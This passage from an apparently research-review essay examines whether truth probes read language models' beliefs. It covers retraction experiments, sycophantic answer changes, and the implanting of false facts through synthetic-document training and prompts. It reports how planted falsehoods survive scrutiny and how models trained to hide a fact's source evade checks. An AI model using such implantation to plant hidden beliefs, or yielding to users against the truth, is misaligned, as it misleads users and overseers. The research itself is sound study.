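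The experiment with "is" also makes it harder to equate the probe's reading with the model's settled view. Llama retracted 25.8 per cent of its wrong birthplace answers without "is", and 57.4 per cent when the word was added after the answer. A probe that reads the answer's last token would give the same scores in both cases, because a later word cannot change the hidden state at that token. Without "is", Llama ended its reply right after the answer in 74 per cent of the birthplace items, which left it no opportunity to retract. Early stopping does not explain why Qwen rarely retracted, since Qwen almost never stopped there, and adding "is" did not increase Llama's retractions on the questions about parents.

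### Other things the probe might measure

A probe trained to prefer real answers to GPT-4-turbo's inventions might have learned to detect plausible answers rather than the model's momentary beliefs. Clinton, for example, is a plausible answer to a question about New York politicians. A control experiment counts against a simple version of this explanation, in which a low score just means that the model was unsure of its answer. If that were so, a measure of uncertainty should also predict retraction, but Yang and Jia report AUROCs of 0.518, 0.533 and 0.505 for uncertainty, all close to chance. The probe could still be detecting a strong association between Clinton and New York, because a model can be unsure which of several plausible people to name. Steering does not exclude this either, since Marks and Tegmark's direction for likely text also changed their models' verdicts, although it was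 a poor guide to truth.

Alternatively, the probe may detect *commitment*, meaning the model's readiness to stand by an answer it has already written. This would explain the correlation with retraction, and it fits the steering results just as well. The probe's training labels don't refer to commitment, but a probe could learn to detect it from them, because a model would presumably be readier to stand by the correct answers in the training set than by the invented ones. A model would have commitment without belief if it stood by an answer it rated as false, for example because it was instructed never to correct itself. A researcher could also look at the reasons a steered model gives when it takes back a right answer. If it gives no reason except that the answer is wrong, commitment is enough to explain the retraction. If it adds a false birthplace and repeats it later when planning a trip,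 something more like a belief has changed.

A third possibility is that the probes simply fail on questions unlike their training questions, as the early truth classifier failed on sentences with "not", but this would not explain why their scores predict retraction. Fine-tuning provides further evidence against it. Yang and Jia trained Llama to follow right answers with "is the correct answer" and wrong ones with "is not the correct answer". On new birthplace questions, it then rejected 84.5 per cent of wrong answers. The original probes, applied to the fine-tuned model without refitting, predicted correctness better than before. The probes can therefore track correctness on these questions when the model's own verdicts do.

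Yang and Jia reasonably infer that fine-tuning gave the model more accurate beliefs, but the training also required the model to reach its verdict by the end of the answer, since the next words state it. The probes might be detecting that verdict as it forms. The directions from the original model still worked after fine-tuning. Subtracting them made Llama reject every wrong answer and nearly every right one, so the states that controlled the old retractions seem to control the new verdicts too.

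### The same labels, a different probe

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* also reports a result suggesting that Llama's hidden states did encode whether its answers were right, which counts against missing information as the reason the truth-trained probe followed the model's errors. Yang and Jia trained a separate probe on Llama's own right and wrong answers, again with correct labels, and it classified 81.9 per cent of similar answers correctly. They then steered each answer by subtracting the direction when this probe classified the answer as wrong and adding it otherwise. With this steering, Llama took back 74.2 per cent of its wrong birthplace answers, and 80.5 per cent of its retractions were justified.

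Both probes learned from correct labels, but one followed the model's judgements and the other followed the truth. This fits the example of the belief reader and the truth detector, because the model's judgements mostly agree with the labels on easy trivia with invented wrong answers but often differ from them on the model's own mistakes. The choice of training questions can therefore matter as much as the choice of labels.

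The success of the truth-following probe does not show how much the model knew while answering. Models often got these questions wrong, so Yang and Jia added some correct answers from the reference data, provided the model could answer the separate questions about them. The wrong answers all came from the model. A probe might therefore get part of its accuracy from detecting answers that the model would not have written itself. This difference in source could also have lowered the first probe's AUROC for correctness, if that probe responded to how readily the model would have given an answer.

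### A frozen probe across a conversation

A probe can also follow the model's errors from one turn of a conversation to the next. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, asked models short factual questions and trained a logistic regression probe on their hidden states to predict whether each first answer was right. He then applied the probe, without retraining it, to the model's second answer, after the user had replied in one of four ways. The user asked again, agreed with the answer, rejected it and suggested a wrong one, or rejected it and supplied the right one.

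Models rarely corrected themselves unless the user supplied the right answer. On 200 trivia questions, Qwen2.5-7B corrected none of its wrong answers when asked again and 65 when given the right answer. When the user suggested a wrong answer, it changed 30 right answers to wrong ones. The table shows how the probe's average score changed for answers with different histories.

| What happened to the answer | Change in the probe's score | Expected if the score tracked truth | Expected if it tracked any answer the model gives |
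|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and still wrong after the user asked again | +0.38 | no change | no change |
| Wrong, then right after the user supplied the answer | +0.64 | rise | no change |
| Right, then wrong after the user suggested a wrong answer | −0.35 | fall | no change |

Neither expectation fits all three rows. Tran concludes that on this model the score goes with *persistence*, the model's tendency to keep an answer, and he makes no claim about belief. Only the first row distinguishes persistence from truth, because in the other two the score moved in the same direction as the truth. A probe that reads belief would also fit the last two rows if the model recognised the right answer when shown it and accepted the wrong one without quite believing it.

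The rise in the first row is odd for a belief, because being asked the same question again gives no new reason to think an answer correct. It may be a sign of growing commitment, but it could also come from applying a probe to second answers after fitting it to first ones. An earlier study of role-playing found that a change of format can shift all of a probe's scores by a constant amount. A constant upward shift would raise the low scores of wrong answers and leave the high scores of right answers almost unchanged, because they are already close to 1. The results roughly fit this pattern. When the user asked again, the average over all 200 answers rose by 0.15, and the 81 answers that stayed wrong account for nearly all of the rise. The rise was just as large when the model repeated its answer word for word. Tran's comparison probes, fitted to shuffled labels, showed almost no rise on this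 model, but that does not exclude a shift, since such probes would move up about as often as down.

After the user suggested a wrong answer, the probe's AUROC for correctness fell from 0.848 to 0.649 on questions it had not been fitted to. A constant shift cannot explain this fall, because it would leave the ranking of answers unchanged. The AUROC of P(True), the model's own estimate of the probability that its answer is true, stayed at about 0.86. For answers that went from right to wrong, P(True) dropped by 0.85 on average, while the probe's score dropped by 0.35. Qwen therefore generally rated its new answer as false when it gave in to the user. If P(True) is the better measure of what Qwen believed, the probe was following something other than Qwen's beliefs.

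The pattern also does not extend to most of the models. When Tran tested the probe on the questions he had fitted it to, its scores for answers that stayed wrong rose in all 24 combinations of model and question set. On held-out questions, the scores rose by 0.32 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.20 for Llama-3-8B, but they fell for Mistral-7B and Phi-4, and the rise for Qwen2-7B was too small to distinguish from zero. For Qwen2.5-14B, they fell when the user asked again and rose when the user agreed. Tran had registered two other hypotheses before the experiment, and neither held up, so the finding about persistence was exploratory. He also ran no steering experiments, so it is unclear whether the state his probe reads influences the answers. He does cite a 2026 study by Kumaran in which a hidden state after the answer encoded whether a model would later give that answer or abstain, and steering changed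 the decision.

These errors do not clearly show commitment either. When Tran offered Qwen2.5-7B the chance to abstain, it did so on 94 per cent of the answers that had stayed wrong and 62 per cent of those that had stayed right. It readily gave up answers on which the probe's score had just risen. But it corrected none of them in a fresh conversation, so it may not have had a better answer. Unlike Yang and Jia, Tran did not select errors that the model could recognise by answering separate questions, so the wrong answers in his experiment could be false beliefs, guesses or gaps in what the model learned. Researchers who plant a false fact in a model at least know which falsehood to look for.

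## False facts introduced by training, prompt or role

Most cake recipes use an oven temperature of about 350°F. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a language model on thousands of invented documents that gave the temperature as 450°F, then tested whether the model had come to believe it. They could use any question about cake temperature as a test because they knew in advance which wrong answer to look for. If the training worked, a probe that reads the model's beliefs should score "Cakes bake at 450°F" as true, while a truth detector would still score it as false.

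### Implanting a false fact

Slocum and colleagues used a method called *synthetic document fine-tuning*. For each false fact, they started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. A language model then proposed types of documents that might mention the fact, such as textbooks and news articles, and wrote and revised about 40,000 documents. The researchers mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B to predict all the text, as in pre-training, without rewarding it for asserting the fact.

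They compared this with two methods that need less computation. In one, another model wrote 20 system prompts designed to convince Llama of the fact, and the researchers kept the most effective. The other, AlphaEdit, changes a model's weights directly so that it gives a new answer about a subject, such as the best temperature for baking cakes.

They tried 24 false facts of four kinds.

| Kind of fact | Example | What the model learned before |
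|---|---|---|
| Event after training ended | Indonesia withdrew its bid to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
| Event before training ended | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join LIV Golf in 2022 | Some text that contradicts it |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that conflicts with it |
| Egregious | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic science that contradicts it |

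The false facts that the unedited model rated least probable were the hardest to implant. On most measures, the probability it gave the false answer accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in success between facts.

### Tests of depth

A model might repeat a claim without relying on it. Slocum and colleagues therefore gave the models tasks where the false fact mattered but was not the topic, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one. Models trained on the documents and models given a system prompt both used most of the false facts, but models edited with AlphaEdit usually did not. The false law of gravity also affected a model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

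The two successful methods gave different results when the researchers challenged the model. In one test, they told the model that its recent training had included something false and asked it to answer from first principles. In others, they asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the false fact, or had a second model argue with it for four turns. Models with a system prompt often gave up the false fact, while models trained on documents usually kept it unless it was egregiously false.

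One false fact was that Kansas voters had approved an amendment removing abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022, when in fact they rejected it. A model given a convincing system prompt said that the amendment had passed. But when the researchers attributed this answer to a different model and asked what was wrong with it, the original model replied that 59 per cent of voters had rejected the amendment, so it had the correct information throughout.

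More reasoning did not undo the training either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and had it think for up to about 1,200 tokens. Its answers barely changed, and it reversed its position while reasoning in at most about 10 per cent of cases. The researchers point out that models may not have been trained to question what they take for granted.

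Training on egregiously false facts had mixed results. A model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Under Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence criterion, this inconsistency would count against saying the model believed the law, although people also apply rules that they would reject on reflection.

### Truth probes on implanted facts

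Slocum and colleagues fitted a standard truth probe to the edited models, using 200 correctly labelled statements about what category something belongs to, such as whether a named company is a company or a plant. They then used the probe to classify the false and correct answers to multiple-choice questions about the implanted facts, scoring each answer separately. They counted a false fact as believed only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the correct answer as false, which would happen a quarter of the time if it classified answers at random.

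After document training, the probe's classifications flipped in this way on most questions, except those about the most egregious false facts. It classified falsehoods as true even though all its training labels were correct, so it was not detecting truth, at least on these questions. This result is some of the best evidence that a truth probe can detect a state that can be false.

However, the probe's classifications also flipped when the false fact came only from a system prompt, and models readily abandoned those facts. The model that said the Kansas amendment had passed could report the real result a moment later. A prompt may produce a short-lived belief, like the momentary beliefs Yang and Jia proposed, but the design of the test suggests a simpler explanation. Each item ended with an answer letter, such as "B", and the probe read the hidden state at that letter. On the easy questions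 used for training, the correct letter was presumably the one the model would have chosen. The probe could therefore have learned to detect whether a letter matched the model's own choice, and its output would flip when a system prompt changed that choice.

Two further results fit this explanation but don't prove it. When the researchers told the models to scrutinise their beliefs, the probe's readings fell more for prompted facts than for facts implanted with documents, just as the models' answers did. The effect of implanting was smaller when the researchers scored full-sentence answers in a conversation instead of letters, but this result is hard to interpret because the probe also favoured many of the false answers in the unedited model.

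Slocum and colleagues ran a stricter test of whether *any* linear probe could separate the implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B and included 20 subjects about which they implanted nothing. They trained a probe with correct labels on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods as false, but it missed all the false events dated after the model's training ended and three of the five dated before.

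For the subtle and egregious facts, hidden states still contained information that set the falsehoods apart, even though the standard probe classified many of the subtle ones as true. Yang and Jia found a similar split, in which one truth-trained probe tracked the model's errors and another tracked the truth. The strict probe was trained on 19 other implanted falsehoods labeled "false", so it could learn whatever distinguished them, which may not be anything the model uses. The strict test also used a smaller model than the standard test, with 40 implanted facts instead of one, so the two results come from different hidden states.

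### Documents marked as false

Slocum and colleagues began each invented document with a sentence stating that it was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, they also listed which claims were false. These disclaimers weakened the egregious beliefs but had little or no effect on the others. When asked directly, the models easily recognised that the documents were untrustworthy.

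An instruction to pretend had a much larger effect. The researchers trained a model on conversations in which a system prompt said that certain claims were false but told the model to act as if they were true. When they removed the system prompt and asked about the claims, the model did not assert them. The same instruction worked less well at the top of documents, where it prevented the egregious beliefs but only weakened the others on one test. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training on pretence changes how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers.

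This matches the distinction between believing and imagining, because a model that only learns to pretend that cakes bake at 450°F need not be making a mistake. Both kinds of training repeat the same false content, so a probe that detects belief should score the sentence about cakes differently in the two models, while a probe that only detects how often a model has seen a claim should score it about the same. Slocum and colleagues compared the models' answers, and running the standard probe on both models would extend the comparison to hidden states.

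### Playing Darwin

A model playing a persona has to pretend to hold a whole set of beliefs at once. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tests models playing ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. For each persona, the researchers wrote 120 *era-believed* statements, false claims that the person would probably have accepted, such as the view, held in Darwin's time, that light travels through an invisible aether. They also wrote 120 *era-false* statements, false claims on similar topics that the person would have rejected. A truth detector should treat both groups alike, while a probe that followed the character's beliefs should raise its scores only for the era-believed statements.

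The researchers' probe, fitted to plain sentences, still separated ordinary true and false statements well in the chat format, with an AUROC of 0.92 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 for Qwen 3 8B. For Llama this held only in late layers, and the probe did no better than chance in layers 24 to 30. A study that used only those layers might have concluded that role-play changed nothing, when its probe simply couldn't tell true statements from false ones.

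They then rescaled the scores so that each model's average false statement scores 0 and its average true statement scores 1. The table compares three kinds of training, with a probe refitted to each trained model. *Persona fine-tuning* trained the model on 300 answers given in character. *Character training* also trained it to prefer such answers to its usual ones and to describe itself as the character. *Emergent misalignment* is the broad misbehaviour that can follow from training on a narrow set of harmful examples, here bad medical advice.

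| Training | Change in probe score, Llama | Change in probe score, Qwen | Claims defended when challenged, Llama | Claims used in later reasoning, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | +0.04 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 | +0.09 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | +0.15 | 56% | 82% |

The probe scores in the last row are for statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse people who committed them, while the percentages cover a wider range of false statements. Nobody had trained the model on any of those claims, so the shift was a side effect rather than an implanted belief. A system prompt, or a set of biographical facts in the prompt, also made models speak in character but changed the probe's readings only slightly.

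After persona fine-tuning, falsehoods believed in the persona's era had an average score of 0.43 in Llama, compared with 0.86 for statements that were both true and accepted at the time. Fine-tuning had raised the falsehoods' score by only 0.05, so they scored about 0.38 before the model took on any role. They may have started that high because old scientific errors sound reasonable and appear in many books. The starting score seems to reflect plausibility or familiarity, so only the increase is evidence of the role's effect.

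The researchers also fitted a probe to separate era-believed from era-false statements. The cosine between its direction and the truth direction was −0.003, where 0 means that they are at right angles and 1 that they are the same. They conclude that the truth probe is not just detecting what the character would say. The result rules out a strong overlap between the two probes, but it does not show what the truth probe measures, since two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to right angles. A statement's truth score did help to predict whether the model would defend it, with the rate rising from about 7 per cent for statements one standard deviation below the average score to 27 per cent for those one standard deviation above.

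The role-play researchers did not train any model on synthetic documents, so we can compare role-play with document training only across studies that use different measures. Slocum and colleagues counted reversed verdicts, while the role-play researchers averaged scores. Still, document training often reversed the probe's verdicts, while persona fine-tuning left the average score for claims believed in the persona's era below the halfway point.

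The two prompting studies are harder to reconcile, because both used Llama 3.3 70B but only Slocum and colleagues found that a prompt made falsehoods look true. Their prompts asserted a particular falsehood as forcefully as possible, while a persona prompt describes a person and leaves the model to infer that person's beliefs. The studies also placed the statement at different points in the conversation, but the role-play researchers rescored their statements in Slocum and colleagues' way and found no important change.

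### Any false fact in the prompt

Document training requires a separate training run for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model that would believe any fact placed between two markers in its system prompt. They wrote about 10,000 false facts and several hundred documents for each. Every training example began with a fact between the markers and continued with a document that assumed the fact was true. They included some true facts so that the model would not learn to treat marked facts as false.

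They then tested the model, Qwen3-8B, on facts that had not appeared in its training. Their *belief rate* is the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning the prompt in either the answer or the written reasoning. On simple questions it was 0.09 for the original model, whose responses usually named the prompt as the source of the fact. It rose to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. But when a user said that authoritative sources disagreed, the trained model abandoned the facts more easily than models trained on documents about one fact.

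Sutradhar and Roger also looked inside the model, using a *Jacobian lens* instead of a truth probe. This method estimates which words a hidden state makes more likely in the model's output. They counted how often words such as "false", "wrong" and "incorrect" appeared in the lens's results while the model was answering. In the original model, many such words appeared when the prompt contained a false fact. In the trained model, the false fact produced no more of them than a true fact did.

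In a useful control, a model trained on documents about one false fact still brought up these words for other false facts, so the method can detect a falsehood that a model has not accepted. When a model would not have gone along with the fact, the researchers had it read text that the trained model had written. The low count may still mean either that the model represented the fact as true or that it followed the prompt without assessing the fact. A truth probe could help distinguish these explanations if the researchers checked that it was not merely detecting the answer the prompt called for.

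In the last stage, they rewarded the model for acting on the fact and never naming the prompt as its source. The belief rate rose again and matched that of document training on some tests. They acknowledge that this reward makes the belief rate harder to trust, because it trained the model on what the rate measures. A model could earn the reward by learning not to mention the prompt. The count of words such as "false" was not part of the reward, so it gives more independent evidence, although training a model not to mention its source might also affect the count.

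### Familiarity and the traces of training

A model trained on 40,000 documents about baking at 450°F becomes very familiar with that figure. Familiarity alone does not easily explain the results of Slocum and colleagues' standard probe, because they required it to classify the false answer as true and the correct answer as false. Reading more about 450°F should not make 350°F less familiar, and one of their models wrote in its reasoning that 350°F is common advice before it settled on 450°F. Probability is a stronger rival explanation, because training that makes "450" a more likely answer makes "350" less likely. A probe that detected likely answers would then reverse both verdicts.

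A control for familiarity would repeat the false claim just as often in text that does not lead the model to believe it, and the training on pretence comes close to this. In the role-play study, the era-false statements control for a general rise in the scores of all falsehoods, and measuring the change from the original model removes any familiarity the statements already had. Neither step would remove familiarity that the character training created.

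Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can also mark a model's hidden states in ways unrelated to belief. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of them with implanted false facts, with the models they came from. They ran both versions on unrelated web text and averaged the difference between their hidden states at each of the first five tokens. Adding this difference to the fine-tuned model's hidden states made it write text resembling its training data, even when asked for a joke about a barista. A language model acting as an investigator identified the general subject of the training for 91 per cent of the models when given these results, compared with 39 per cent for the best investigator without them.

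The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. Every training document concerned the same subject, so a model could predict them better by always representing that subject. When the researchers removed the difference, the fine-tuned models did worse on their training documents, but two of the three models tested did better on ordinary text.

These traces are unlikely to explain why the standard probe classified implanted falsehoods as true. The items with the false and correct answers differ only in their last letter, so a constant trace would be present in both and could not shift the probe's output in opposite directions. But such a trace could well explain why the strict probe identified so many falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues found that a probe of this kind relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for things being normal or unsurprising. Their synthetic documents contained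 far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, so the probe may have detected the style of the documents rather than the falsity of the facts.

Slocum and colleagues controlled for this by implanting *true* facts in the same way, so that both the true and the false facts carried traces of training. When they left the implanted true facts out of the probe's training, the probe identified more of the false events from before the model's training ended, presumably because the traces alone were now enough to identify them. The control does not cover every difference, because a document arguing for something false may need to put more stress on how surprising it is than a document arguing for something true.

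Another remedy is to mix ordinary text into the training data, which Minder and colleagues found greatly reduced the traces. When ordinary text made up half the data, none of their investigators averaged more than 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 meant identifying only the general subject. Slocum and colleagues used this proportion in their main experiments. In the smallest Llama model that Minder and colleagues tried, however, adding ordinary text also weakened the implanted fact.

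Document training might also make a model worse at telling true from false in general, and a probe might then score an implanted falsehood as true for that reason alone. Sutradhar and Roger found that such training damaged Qwen3-8B's ability to tell real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts or a made-up mineral. Researchers can check for this problem by testing whether false statements on other subjects still score as false. Slocum and colleagues confirmed that their standard probes still worked on other sets of simple statements, and their strict probes were accurate on subjects other than the implanted ones.

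### Correcting a false belief

Researchers can also start with a false belief and watch what happens when training removes it. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) did this in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, using Qwen3-4B-Base and short programming tasks. Some of the errors were the model's own. Python rounds 54.5 to 54, for example, because it rounds halves to the nearest even number, but the model said 55. In 61 per cent of its attempts at such problems, the model gave the answer this false belief predicts. The researchers planted other errors, such as reading "at most 7" as "less than 7".

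In *self-play*, a model writes its own tasks, tries to solve them and trains on its successful solutions. In this experiment, the model attempted each task eight times, and the researchers kept the tasks on which one to seven attempts matched an answer key. When the key came from running a program the model had written, the program contained the planted misreading too, and the share of correct answers never rose above 3 per cent. When the key came from a program by the original model, which did not have the misreading, the share rose to between 23 and 58 per cent after three rounds.

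For three of the four beliefs, Chauhan and colleagues tested the model on 100 diagnostic items and 50 controls. Controls are items on which the false belief and the truth give the same answer. They had no controls for the fourth belief, a misreading of "the *k*-th smallest", because it always gives the wrong answer. For "at most", a control is a list that does not contain the limit. With the list 3, 5, 7, 9, asking how many numbers are at most 7 is a diagnostic item, and asking how many are at most 6 is a control.

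| Rule the model follows | At most 7 (diagnostic) | At most 6 (control) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reading | 3 | 2 |
| "Less than" | 2 | 2 |
| Also counts the next number above a missing limit | 3 | 3 |

The last rule gives the right answer to the diagnostic item but the wrong answer to the control, and the models increasingly followed it as training corrected the misreading. In the third round, between 18 and 38 per cent of their answers to the controls were too high. A test with only diagnostic items would have missed these errors. The tasks the models wrote for themselves almost never included a list without the limit, so almost nothing in their training counted against the new rule. The cow in Fodor's example was likewise absent during learning.

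Chauhan and colleagues also recorded answers that matched neither the truth nor the false belief. In two runs that gave the models no tasks about "at most", the misreading became less common only because other wrong answers became more common, so fewer signs of the false belief did not mean that the models had come to believe the truth.

The planted misreading may not be a false belief. A model that takes "at most 7" to mean "less than 7" may be wrong about English, or it may be correctly answering the question as it understands it. The researchers settled this by convention. The rounding error is a clearer case, because running Python shows what 54.5 rounds to.

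They judged beliefs by the models' answers and did not use truth probes, but their design would suit a probe well. Before the correction, a belief reader should score both "In Python, rounding 54.5 gives 55" and "In Python, rounding 55.5 gives 56" as true. The second sentence is correct under either rule, so it serves as a control. One of the corrected models began rounding halves towards zero in some cases. If it now believed that this was the rule, it would be right about 54.5 and wrong about 55.5. A belief reader would then score the second sentence as false, while a truth detector would still score it as true, so the former control would now distinguish the two.
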